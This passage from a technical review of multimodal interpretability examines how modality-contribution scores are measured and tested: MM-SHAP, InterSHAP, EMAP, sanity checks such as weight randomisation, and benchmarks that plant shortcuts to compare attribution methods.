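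The results are weaker evidence of unimodal collapse, which Parcalabescu and Frank say occurs to different degrees and in different directions. Every average in the table is between 35% and 65%, with a standard deviation of about 12% across individual inputs. The score has a further limit, which the version of ALBEF trained for question answering shows. On MSCOCO, this model could no longer do the task and classified every random caption as a match, but it still received a text share. Parcalabescu and Frank consider it an advantage that their score works where accuracy is uninformative. But a share measures only the relative effect of each modality on the output, not how much the output changed.

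All six models date from 2019 to 2021 and score captions or choose answers from a list. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, although researchers still use MM-SHAP for comparison.

### Measuring the interaction with InterSHAP, SHAPE and EMAP

MM-SHAP has no interaction term. Three other methods are meant to measure the joint effect directly, but they can produce very different results for the same model because they measure different outputs.

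| Method | What it tracks | What stands in for a missing modality | Needs correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterSHAP | The model's output for each class | A masked input | No |
| SHAPE | Accuracy | Zeros, or the most common class if both are missing | Yes |
| EMAP | Accuracy after removing the interaction | An average over other examples | Yes |

Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, define InterSHAP as the fraction of a model's behaviour that comes from interactions. For one input with two modalities it reduces to

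$$\frac{|\Phi_{IT}|}{|\Phi_I| + |\Phi_T| + |\Phi_{IT}|}.$$

This gives 0% for the additive toy model, 33% for the redundant one and 100% for the joint one. The absolute values remove the sign, so a model with main effects of 1 and 1 and an interaction of +1 also gets 33%, though it behaves differently from the redundant model.

Wenderoth and colleagues tested InterSHAP on artificial data with known structure. When the answer depended on combining both modalities through an exclusive-or rule (true if exactly one of two conditions holds), InterSHAP gave the rule itself a score of 99.7% and a trained network 98.0%. When one modality contained all the information, the scores were 0% and 0.2%. The network scored 38.6% on data that repeated the same information in both modalities. It scored 57.8% on random data, where it could do no better than chance, so InterSHAP measures what a network computes,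 whether or not the computation is useful.

To score a whole dataset, InterSHAP averages each signed effect over the inputs before taking absolute values. Wenderoth and colleagues chose this so that random errors would cancel, but real interactions can cancel too. If both main effects are always 1, and the interaction is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, the dataset's score is 0%, while the average of the scores for single inputs is 33%.

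InterSHAP scores also change with the number of modalities. In the exclusive-or test, the network's score fell from 98.0% with two modalities to 88.8% with three and 64.1% with four. At least part of the fall may come from the formula, which builds on the older interaction index and has terms only for single modalities and pairs. For a model whose output is the product of all its inputs, the formula gives 100% with two modalities, 75% with three and 67% with four, even though the output depends on every input in each case.

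Two recent papers use InterSHAP to check whether a new training method makes models combine their inputs more. In *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), an added training objective raised the score from 5.78% to 7.32% on a humour dataset and from 1.34% to 2.54% on hospital data. The paper takes this as strong evidence of richer complementary interactions. But InterSHAP ignores the sign of an interaction, so a growing overlap between the modalities could also have raised the score. Over 90% of the measured behaviour still came from the modalities' separate effects. *MSCR* (2026) supports its higher InterSHAP scores with a second measure, based on how often the full model is right when single-modality predictors are wrong. This is better evidence that the model gains from combining modalities.

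The cooperation score in *SHAPE* has the same form as $\Phi_{IT}$, with accuracy as the target, and keeps its sign. On SNLI's pairs of premises and hypotheses, cooperation was 42.5 for an early-fusion model and 10.6 for a late-fusion one. On the labelled tweets with images, it was close to zero for every model.

The SNLI results also show how Shapley values divide credit for an interaction. In the early-fusion model, the premise had a contribution score of 21.3, almost exactly half of the cooperation score. Since a Shapley value is the main effect plus half the interaction, the premise's main effect was about zero, and nearly all of its score came from its interaction with the hypothesis. This makes sense, because a premise alone gives no information about its relation to the hypothesis. A model trained only on premises was right 33.8% of the time, about chance with three possible answers.

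EMAP, the test that Hessel and Lee introduced in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, works as follows:

1. Run the model on every pairing of the $N$ texts with the $N$ images, including pairs that don't belong together.
2. Average each text's scores over all images, and each image's scores over all texts.
3. For each original pair, add its two averages and subtract the average over all pairings.
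4. Compare the accuracy of these new scores with the accuracy of the original model.

Hessel and Lee prove that the new scores have the lowest squared error over all the pairings of any additive approximation to the model. The procedure needs $N^2$ model runs for $N$ examples, so where the full data would have required too much computation, they used random samples of 500 examples, which take 250,000 runs each.

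On VQA2, a dataset designed so that a model needs both the picture and the question, removing the interactions lowered LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5%. Always giving the most common answer scored 23.4%. On six of seven tasks with social media posts, which were not designed to require both modalities, the best model lost almost nothing. On one set of tweets labelled by sentiment, a model able to learn interactions reached 80.9%, and it still reached 80.7% when they were removed. A linear model reached 76.1%, so almost all of the better model's advantage must have come from treating each modality separately in a more flexible way.

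A model can have interactions even if EMAP barely lowers its accuracy. If both features of the joint toy model can be 0 or 1, EMAP turns its scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 into 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25, but with a threshold of 0.5, every decision stays the same. An additive model can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible yes/no rules for two such features, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. EMAP therefore detects the interactions that change decisions, while InterSHAP also counts those that only change the scores.

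Liang and colleagues propose a test that requires less computation. It differentiates the score with respect to a feature of one modality and then a feature of the other. This second derivative is always zero in an additive model. It is 1 in the joint toy model, but 0 in the redundant one at the actual input, where the score has levelled off. A test at a single point therefore misses redundancy for the same reason that ordinary gradients miss saturated features.

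### The objection from information theory

*Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* argues that scores based on perturbation or accuracy confuse two things: how informative a modality is in itself, and how much of its value arises only in combination with another. It proposes to replace them with partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$ give about an output $Y$ into four amounts:

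$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S.$$

Redundant information $R$ is available from either input, unique information $U_1$ or $U_2$ is available from only one of them, and synergistic information $S$ is available only from both together. Suppose each variable is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the inputs are always equal and the output copies them, $R$ is one bit. If the inputs are independent and the output is 1 exactly when they differ, $S$ is one bit.

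The objection holds for any method that reports only one number per modality. In the joint toy model, removing the image eliminates the whole score, even though the image alone contributes nothing. The SNLI premise is a real case of the same kind. But perturbation can avoid this problem, because scores for all four coalitions are enough to separate the main effects from the interaction.

The paper's own score, each modality's share of the unique information, doesn't solve the problem either. It leaves out redundant and synergistic information, so it is undefined in both single-bit examples. In the paper's tests on artificial data, the score was about 50/50 whether the two inputs were added or multiplied, so, like Shapley values, it doesn't distinguish additive from joint models.

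In another of its tests, replacing the text with meaningless filler lowered the average text share only from 57.4% to 52.3%, which raises doubts about the estimates. The paper acknowledges that its estimates, which require grouping the model's internal features into clusters, are sensitive to noise in those features.

An input can also carry information about the answer that the model doesn't use. Suppose that every caption in a dataset agrees with its picture, and that one model uses only the picture while another uses only the caption. Both models give the same answers on every example, so decomposing the information that the inputs carry about those answers gives the same result for both. Replacing a caption with one that contradicts the picture distinguishes the models, because only the second changes its answer. Measuring internal features can help if a model has discarded one of the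 inputs, but a feature can be informative without affecting the answer.

The word "redundant" means different things in the two approaches. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, swapping 0 and 1 everywhere turns the redundant toy model into the joint one. Information doesn't depend on how the values are labelled, so the decomposition gives both models the same four amounts. The Shapley–Taylor interaction is −1 for the redundant model and +1 for the joint one because it measures the effect of going from a baseline of 0 to an input of 1. A negative interaction therefore depends on the model, the input and the baseline, and doesn't imply that the image and the text contain the same information.

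Information decomposition is better suited to describing data and matching models to it. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023), on which the 2025 paper builds, estimates the four amounts separately for datasets and for the predictions of trained models. For a new dataset, it picks the type of model whose amounts are most similar to the dataset's. The chosen models reached over 96% of the performance achieved by trying every type.

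## Tests of whether an attribution depends on the model

Even a method with a fair rule for dividing credit can produce a share that has little to do with what the model learned. The share may mostly reflect the size of the input features, the architecture, or a part of the logits that never affects the prediction. Researchers test for these faults by changing the model or its input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the attributions.

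### Randomising the weights or the labels

An edge detector traces the outlines in a picture without a trained model, yet its output looks much like the maps from some popular saliency methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) concluded from this that a map's appearance is poor evidence of its quality, and proposed two tests.

The parameter randomisation test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and compares the attributions before and after. Adebayo and colleagues worked down from the output layer, randomising one more layer or block at each step until no learned weights remained. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest unchanged.

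The data randomisation test compares a network trained on the correct labels with one trained on shuffled labels. The second network can fit its training set only by memorising it, and it does no better than chance on new examples. In both tests, attributions that are the same for the two networks can't explain anything the original network learned.

Adebayo and colleagues tested a photograph classifier, Inception v3, and small networks that classify images of digits and clothing.

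| Method | Effect of randomising the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | Maps changed | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM (its product with Grad-CAM) | Maps hardly changed | Fail |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs changed, but the pattern of absolute values partly survived | Depends on the measure |

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The absolute values stayed correlated, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks were randomised. This is because both methods multiply by the input, so pixels with large values tend to get large attributions whatever the weights are.

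This matters for modality shares because many of them use absolute values. Suppose the image features are 3, 0, 0 and 4, the text features are 1 and 1, and every gradient is 0.1. Gradient times input gives the image 0.7 and the text 0.2, so the image share is 78%. If randomising the weights flips the signs of one image gradient and one text gradient, the attributions become −0.3, 0, 0 and 0.4 for the image and 0.1 and −0.1 for the text. The image share computed from absolute values is still 78%, although the signed totals have fallen to 0.1 for the image and 0 for the text.

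In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomised the weights of an image classifier and a BERT sentiment classifier. Integrated gradients kept much of their structure for images but not for text. They explain that integrated gradients multiply by the input, which copies the outlines of a picture into its map. For text, they summed the attributions within each token, so positive and negative values cancelled. Part of the difference may come from the measures, since they compared image maps by structural similarity and text maps by cosine similarity. Rank correlations were close to zero for both.

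Cancellation within tokens can by itself skew a modality's share. Suppose random weights give every number in the input an attribution of size 1 with a random sign. Adding the absolute values over an image patch of 768 numbers gives 768. If the attributions for a text token of the same size are summed before taking the absolute value, the result averages only about 22. With equal numbers of patches and tokens, the image's share would be 97%, even though the weights are random.

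### Criticisms of the test

A correct map can also stay the same after randomisation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so maps from trained and untrained networks could both reasonably highlight it. They designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the test, as plain gradients did. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful map must depend on the model, but they doubt that the test is strict enough to choose between methods.

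Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that guided backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test but clearly beat several gradient methods at predicting the effects of occlusion. They trace the conflict to two faults in the test. One is that the usual similarity measure includes the covariance between two maps, which is zero on average if the maps consist of independent random numbers. A method that ignores the model and returns random numbers would therefore get an excellent score.

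The other fault is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a feature, the layers above can't either, so a faithful method should give the feature no attribution before or after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of an image classifier, areas such as grass and a lake's surface remained irrelevant. In a ResNet, whose skip connections carry signals around each block, randomising a single layer left many logits strongly correlated with their original values. Most current multimodal models use transformers, which also have skip connections, so the same caution applies to them.

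The result of a randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), an image classifier's built-in attribution map after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original. But the rank correlation across patches was negative, and the overlap between the top 10% of patches in each map fell to 0.109, about the level expected by chance. Cosine similarity is even less useful for modality shares, because shares of 60/40 and 40/60 have a similarity of 0.92 even though the dominant modality has changed.

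### Running the test on a modality share

Passing the test with heatmaps doesn't guarantee passing it with modality shares. If random weights merely shuffle the attributions among the patches, the rank correlation drops to zero but the image's total stays the same. The share needs a test of its own:

1. Compute the image's share for a set of inputs with the trained model. If the method involves random sampling, repeat it to see how much the share varies by itself.
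2. Make several untrained copies of the model, each with new random weights drawn as they would be at the start of training.
3. Compute the shares again with the same inputs, baselines and pooling rule. Keep the trained model's answer as the target, because an untrained model's top answer is arbitrary.
4. Compare the shares input by input, in percentage points, as well as on average.
5. Compare the totals before normalising. An untrained model may barely respond to either modality and still get a share of 55%.
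6. Randomise the image encoder, the text encoder and the fusion layers separately, to find out which part of the model the share depends on.

The comparison in step 4 matters because averages can agree by accident. For example, two methods might give the image the same share in a trained model but different shares in an untrained copy.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
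| Trained model, either method | 80% | 30% | 70% | 20% | 50% |
| Untrained model, method A | 78% | 33% | 69% | 20% | 50% |
| Untrained model, method B | 49% | 52% | 50% | 49% | 50% |

Method A's shares follow the inputs and hardly depend on the weights. Method B's shares depend on the weights, although its average is the same. The untrained values are also a useful reference because an architecture can favour one modality before training, as the skewed shares in untrained robot policies showed.

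A share can be correct even if it stays the same when step 6 randomises the fusion layers. If an image encoder has collapsed during training and gives the same output for every picture, the image's share should be 0% before and after randomisation. But gradient times input always splits a dot product 50/50, which is a real failure.

Shuffling the labels is less suitable for this purpose because it requires retraining, which takes a lot of compute for a large model, and because it doesn't isolate a modality. *Merit* (2026) explains the second problem for models that combine audio with brain recordings to identify what a listener is attending to. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between the answer and both inputs, so a model that uses only the audio also falls to chance, which hides the shortcut. *Merit* instead shuffles the recordings between test examples, so that only a model that uses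 them loses accuracy.

Shuffling several modalities together can also hide a change in one modality's contribution. In *Merit*'s example, brain recordings alone contribute 0.40 to performance. When eye-tracking data is added, the two together contribute 0.55, but the contribution of the brain recordings falls to 0.20. A joint shuffle would show only the rise from 0.40 to 0.55.

### Shifting the input without changing the model's output

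If a change to the input has no effect on the model, it should have no effect on the attributions either. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, call this requirement input invariance and test it with a simple construction. A neuron in the first layer computes $w^\top x + b$ from the input $x$. They add a constant vector $m$ to every input and change the neuron's bias to $b - w^\top m$, so that

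$$w^\top (x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b .$$

Every later layer receives the same numbers as before, so the predictions and the gradients stay the same.

Kindermans and colleagues compared two versions of a digit classifier that made the same predictions, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both versions, so guided backpropagation passes this test although it failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. Gradient times input gave different maps because it multiplies the same gradients by different pixel values. Integrated gradients failed with an all-zero baseline but passed with a baseline that used the darkest pixel value in the shifted data.

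That baseline failed too when the shift was a checkerboard pattern instead of a single value. Kindermans and colleagues could even work backwards from a map to a shift. To make gradient times input produce a chosen map $\hat{s}$ for an input $x$, they set

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\partial f / \partial x} - x ,$$

dividing pixel by pixel. With $\hat{s}$ set to a hand-drawn cat, and the shift limited to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible, the explanation for a digit showed a cat. They warn that a person would notice this in a picture but might miss a similar distortion in audio or text.

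Readers can't check a modality share by eye, as they can a heatmap of a cat. The example with different pixel scales showed that the share from gradient times input depends on where zero lies, and a suitable shift can move the share to almost any value. If the score is $2p + t$, with a pixel $p = 0.9$ and a text feature $t = 1$, the image's share is 64%. Shifting the pixel by −0.9 gives 0%, and shifting it by 48.6 gives 99%.

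Integrated gradients avoids the problem if the baseline is shifted by the same $m$ as the input. The difference between input and baseline in the shifted model is then $(x + m) - (x' + m) = x - x'$, and the gradients along the path are also unchanged. The checkerboard caused the problem because the uniform baseline no longer represented the same image as before. The replacement values used in occlusion and Shapley values also have to shift with the input.

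One can test a modality's share by adding a constant to its features, subtracting that constant in a new first step of the model, and shifting the baseline by the same amount. The model's predictions stay the same, so any change in the share comes from an arbitrary choice of zero. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, includes this test alongside parameter randomisation.

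### Adding the same function to every logit

A model can also change internally without any change in its predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider a classifier that turns logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities with the softmax function. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged:

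$$\frac{e^{z_c + g}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{z_c}}{e^{g} \sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

The gradient of each logit does change, from $\partial z_c / \partial x$ to $\partial z_c / \partial x + \partial g / \partial x$. If $g$ depends only on the image, the added term affects every image attribution and no text attribution.

Suppose a model chooses between answers A and B using an image feature $u = 1$ and a text feature $t = 1$. The logit for A is $u + 3t$, and the logit for B is 0. We then add $g = ku$ to both logits. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give the same results as each other when the baseline is zero.

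| $k$ | Logit of A | Logit of B | Probability of A | Image share, logit of A | Image share, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | −1 | 0.982 | 0% | 25% |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.982 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.982 | 50% | 25% |
| 26 | 30 | 26 | 0.982 | 90% | 25% |

These four models behave identically, but the image's share of A's logit can be anything from 0% to just under 100%. Perturbation has the same problem. Replacing the image $u$ with a baseline $u'$ changes every logit by an extra $g(u) - g(u')$, whether or not the text is present, so the image's Shapley value rises by the same amount.

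The log-odds are unaffected because $g$ cancels. For any number of answers,

$$\log\frac{p_c}{1 - p_c} = z_c - \log \sum_{j \neq c} e^{z_j} ,$$

and adding $g$ to every logit adds it to both terms on the right. It also cancels in the difference between two logits, $z_A - z_B$, which makes this difference a good target when the question is why the model preferred A to B. Where a model has a single yes/no output converted by a logistic function, the logit already equals the log-odds and the problem doesn't arise.

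In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, the logit heatmap of a deliberately altered classifier kept highlighting the upper left corner of the picture. Logit gradients can also mislead when nobody has tampered with the model. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine $g$, the term added equally to every logit. Lerma and Lucas note that two training runs could therefore produce models with the same outputs but very different logit gradients. A difference between two models' logit-based shares may have nothing to do with how they make predictions.

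Srinivas and Fleuret also ask why logit gradients usually look sensible when they could be almost anything. They interpret a logit as an estimate of how likely the input and the class are to occur together. The part shared by all the logits would then reflect how typical the input is, regardless of its class, so part of an image's logit-based share may be credit for looking like an ordinary photograph. For tests that delete pixels, they recommend recording changes in probability or accuracy rather than logits. Using the difference between two logits also meets their objection.

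More generally, training can alter a model's gradient explanations without affecting its performance.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

An attribution that depends on the model as it should can still fail to answer a user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies questions about what a model would do if a feature were slightly different, such as whether a small increase would raise the score. Its theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and is linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley-value methods, have both properties.

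The theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of values that the question is about, and the set of possible models must include simple piecewise linear functions, as the set of ordinary neural networks does.

Under these conditions, no method of interpreting the attributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing. Three piecewise linear models of a single feature show why. In each, the feature's baseline is 0 and its actual value is 1.

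| Score at 0 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 1 | Attribution | Effect of a small increase from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Raises the score |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Lowers the score |

Completeness fixes the attribution at 1 in each case, because it depends only on the scores at the two ends. A positive attribution therefore doesn't imply that increasing the feature would raise the score, and an attribution of zero doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature.

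The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible model, so real models could be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether attributions could show if increasing a feature would help more than decreasing it, and if the model was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, but no method did so on images.

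They propose stating the question precisely and testing it by running the model on altered inputs. If the model's output never changes faster than its input, their formula requires only five runs to tell whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%, and to be right over 90% of the time. For ten features changing together, it requires roughly 20,000 runs. It is therefore easy to test a few specified changes to a photograph this way, but infeasible to search through every small change.

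### Whether it applies to two whole modalities

A user of a modality score may want to know whether a slightly different picture would change the answer. The theorem applies to this question, and Bilodeau and colleagues extend it to groups of features, so neither the attributions of all the pixels nor their total can settle the question. Shapley values for two whole modalities can't settle it for a simpler reason, which is that none of the four coalition scores measures what the model does with a slightly altered picture.

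The theorem does not apply when the question is instead how replacing the whole picture with the baseline would change the prediction, because the baseline is then part of the question. Running the model once more with the baseline in place of the picture gives the answer. The modality share may not answer this question, because Shapley values can give the same 50/50 split whether the model needs both modalities or either is enough. The four coalition scores (both modalities, each alone, and neither) are therefore worth reporting along with the share.

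Dropping the baseline would not fix complete methods. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives a short proof. If a model always outputs 5, no feature affects its output, so every attribution should be 0. But without a baseline to subtract, the attributions would have to add up to 5.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a broader negative result in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if knowing it narrows the models that could have produced it to a less complex set. By this standard, even gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope at one point doesn't limit how the model behaves a short distance away. Gradients become informative if the model's slope and curvature are known to be small. Another option is to show that an explanation holds throughout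 a region around the input. This suggests recomputing a modality's share with slightly cropped pictures and reworded questions, and reporting the range.

Grouping features may help in some cases. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions of correlated features, while attributions to groups can succeed. Its method learns the groups, whereas modalities are fixed in advance by the type of input. A word and the object it names in a photograph may form a more natural group than two distant corners of that photograph.

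Sarpong and Commey (2026) draw a more moderate conclusion from such problems. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, they argue that attributions have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them, and offer a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. No complete ranking can then be both faithful to each model and stable across training runs with different random seeds. Likewise, if captions repeat what their pictures show, one training run may produce a model that relies on the picture and another a model that relies on the caption. The paper proposes averaging over several models, which would give each modality a stable share of about 50% in this case. That figure describes the training procedure but would be wrong for either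 model.

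## Comparing methods on models whose reliance is known

Modality shares can depend on the model's weights, stay the same when the input's zero point shifts, and still be largest for the wrong modality. An experimenter needs a model whose reliance on each modality is already known to detect this error.

Agreement between methods is a poor substitute for testing them on a model whose reliance is known. *Conditional Evidence Reconstruction and Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Diagnosis* (2026) compares its modality contributions with two kinds of Shapley values on two medical datasets. All three methods ranked MRI scans first on one dataset, and behaviour and environment first on the other. But the Shapley values came from separately trained classifiers, so the agreement may only show which inputs are most informative in the data. Several methods can also share a bias, such as one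 towards whichever modality has more units.

### Building a model with a known answer

The simplest approach is to make one modality useless. If the label depends only on the image, and each image comes with unrelated text, a classifier can beat chance only by using the image.

Real photographs and reports need more work because they already contain evidence about the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, first weaken that evidence. They keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add a mark, such as a watermark, that matches the new label. With two classes, a model that ignores the mark has an expected accuracy of at most

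$$p^* = \max(r, 1-r).$$

With $r = 0.5$, the original content doesn't predict the new label at all, so a model that is right 95% of the time must be using the watermark. With $r = 0.8$, a model could be right 80% of the time without the watermark, so 95% accuracy would show only that it relies on the watermark to some extent.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to tell similar bird species apart with $r = 0.5$, and 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For these 70, nearly all the attribution should fall within the altered area. None of the five methods tested achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in altered areas that covered 40% of the picture. In a similar experiment with beer reviews, only the articles "a" and "the" predicted the label. The articles received 8.6% of the model's attention weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the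 words.

Adding a cue without weakening the other evidence doesn't guarantee that a model will rely on the cue. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a model trained to distinguish two pictures, each with one object in the centre and another at the edge. Either object was enough to identify the picture. The trained model was always right when given only the edge objects but did no better than chance when given only the central ones, so it had not learned to use the central objects. Because a model can rely on any one of several redundant inputs, Wenderoth and colleagues had no expected score for their redundant data.

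Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, check the trained model directly. They supplement a text dataset with examples in which an invented token determines the label, then train one model with these examples and another without them. On test texts that all contain the token, the first model should be right almost every time and the second should perform at chance. Their models met both conditions, with accuracies of at least 99.7% for the first and 50% for the second.

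Their results also show that a method can work on one model and fail on another. When a single token was planted, gradient times input ranked it first in practically every text for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word. For the transformer BERT, it ranked the token first in only 29–59% of texts, depending on the dataset. How the gradient was pooled over each word's embedding mattered just as much. In BERT, the L2 norm found the token 99% of the time, but the plain mean found it only 41% of the time.

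### Classifiers that depend on one modality

Hasić and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind to compare modality scores, including their own Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA). Each input pairs a picture of a coloured handwritten digit with a text record containing an independently chosen number. One classifier learned to predict the digit in the picture, and another the number in the text. Both use the vision-language model Gemma-3-4B, with a small two-layer network trained on its representation of the final token. Their test accuracies were 95.4% and 100%, respectively.

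The comparison includes two methods not yet described. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from the model's outputs for randomly masked inputs. EAGLE searches for parts of the input that are sufficient or necessary for the output. The table shows the image's average share over 100 inputs per classifier, and how often the correct modality had the largest share. All values are averages over three random seeds.

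| Method | Image share, image decides | Image share, text decides | Correct, image decides | Correct, text decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 83.9% | 77.3% | 94.3% | 12.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 63.1% | 51.6% | 99.7% | 40.0% |
| MM-SHAP | 45.0% | 35.4% | 28.0% | 97.0% |
| EAGLE | 55.9% | 30.7% | 67.7% | 93.7% |
| MultiViz | 51.7% | 26.5% | 57.3% | 100% |
| InterSHAP | 91.2% | 2.0% | 100% | 100% |
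| CMA | 87.7% | 4.8% | 100% | 100% |

A high score on one classifier is little evidence by itself that a method works, because a rule that always answers "image" would be right for every input of the first classifier and none of the second, an average of 50%. Across the two classifiers, gradient times input averages 53%, MM-SHAP 62.5% and KernelSHAP 70%.

For these three methods, most of the attribution doesn't depend on which modality decides the prediction. Gradient times input gives the image only 6.6 percentage points more when the image decides than when the text does. If part of the attribution follows the deciding modality and the rest is the same for both classifiers, then 6.6% follows the deciding modality, 77.3% always goes to the image and 16.1% always goes to the text. For MM-SHAP, the corresponding figures are 9.6%, 35.4% and 55.0%.

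Hasić and colleagues don't explain these leanings, so any explanation is an inference from how the methods work. For gradient times input, the likely cause is that the image has more features. The two classifiers are also built on the same pretrained model, and much of the gradient's pattern may come from that shared part.

MM-SHAP's result needs a different explanation because the method uses about as many image patches as text tokens. Exact Shapley values are zero for any token that never affects the output, yet MM-SHAP gave the text a 55% share when only the image mattered. Either the classifier responded to partly masked text, or sampling errors added up when the absolute values were summed. InterSHAP masked the whole text at once and gave it a share of only 1.8%, which makes sampling error more likely. Such errors would favour the text if the records had more tokens than the pictures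 had patches.

InterSHAP and CMA probably scored perfectly because they treat each modality as a single player and so have no small errors to add up. InterSHAP used ordinary masking, so generated replacements like CMA's were not needed for a perfect score on this test.

For the classifier that reports the digit in the picture, the accuracy-based method in *SHAPE* assigned 10.0% to the image and 87.8% to the interaction between image and text, even though the text contains no information about that digit. A plausible explanation is that the replacement for the missing text disrupted the classifier, so it worked only when the picture came with a normal text. If a label depends on one modality, a successful model must use that modality, but its output may still respond to the other.

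The test is also easy, because a single modality determines the prediction. A method could pass it and still give an 80/20 split where 60/40 would be right. Hasić and colleagues trained a third classifier that has to output both numbers, and they showed that a modality's share falls towards zero as they corrupt its content. They point out that the zero at complete corruption follows from the method's arithmetic, because the modality then no longer differs from its replacement.

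The evidence comes from synthetic data and one small model. The same group invented one of the competing methods, designed the benchmark and chose how to pool some of the other methods' scores. The tie with InterSHAP makes favouritism less of a concern, but replication by another group would be more convincing.

Testing explanations on people can miss a bias toward one modality. Liang and colleagues evaluated MultiViz by asking people to predict LXMERT's answers to questions about pictures. Participants were right 81.7% of the time with the full explanation, against 55.0% when they saw only which parts of each modality were important. This is good evidence that the full explanation is useful, but little evidence about whether the method divides credit correctly between image and text.

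### Detecting planted shortcuts

Hasić and colleagues also tested whether modality scores can find predictions that depend on a shortcut. In a second set of digit data, a 3-by-3-pixel mark in the corner indicated the digit 0 in 2% of inputs, and a line beginning "Site:" in the text identified the digit in another 2%. They also trained a classifier on 2,182 chest X-rays with reports, where a hospital marker in 6% of the images indicated "abnormal". They kept only test inputs for which the classifier followed the shortcut despite contradictory evidence.

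An input counted as unusual if its signed contributions of image, text and interaction were far from those of the 25th most similar member of a reference group. The corner mark raised the image's average share from 39.6% to 74.9%, and the hospital marker raised it from 18.8% to 77.7%.

In the next table, detection is the probability that a shortcut-driven prediction looks more unusual than a normal one, so 0.5 is chance. Overlap measures how well a method locates the mark in the image. It is the area shared by the mark and the highlighted region, divided by the area the two cover together.

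| Method | Detection, digits | Detection, X-rays | Overlap, corner mark | Overlap, hospital marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.713 | 0.460 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.774 | 0.655 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| MM-SHAP | 0.438 | 0.360 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| EAGLE | 0.808 | 0.995 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| MultiViz | 0.681 | 0.675 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| InterSHAP | 0.985 | 1.000 | none | none |
| CMA | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

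CMA and InterSHAP detect the shortcut equally well, but CMA also locates it. EAGLE's near-perfect detection on X-rays shows that a method biased toward one modality can still be useful for detection. If the bias is constant, comparing each input with the model's usual profile cancels it.

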